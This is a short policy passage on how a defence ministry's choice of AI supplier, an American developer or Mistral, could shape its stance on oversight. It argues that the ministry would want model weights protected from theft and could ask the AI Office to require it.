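This dispute is about procurement, and either choice of supplier could make a defence ministry less willing to support strict oversight. A ministry that relied on an American developer would need to stay on good terms with it, and one that had invested in Mistral would not want to raise Mistral's costs. But both would have a direct interest in protecting the model's weights, since an enemy with a stolen copy could study the system for weaknesses. The Code of Practice does not always require protection against foreign intelligence services.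 A defence ministry could ask the AI Office to make that protection compulsory without claiming any new powers over AI.
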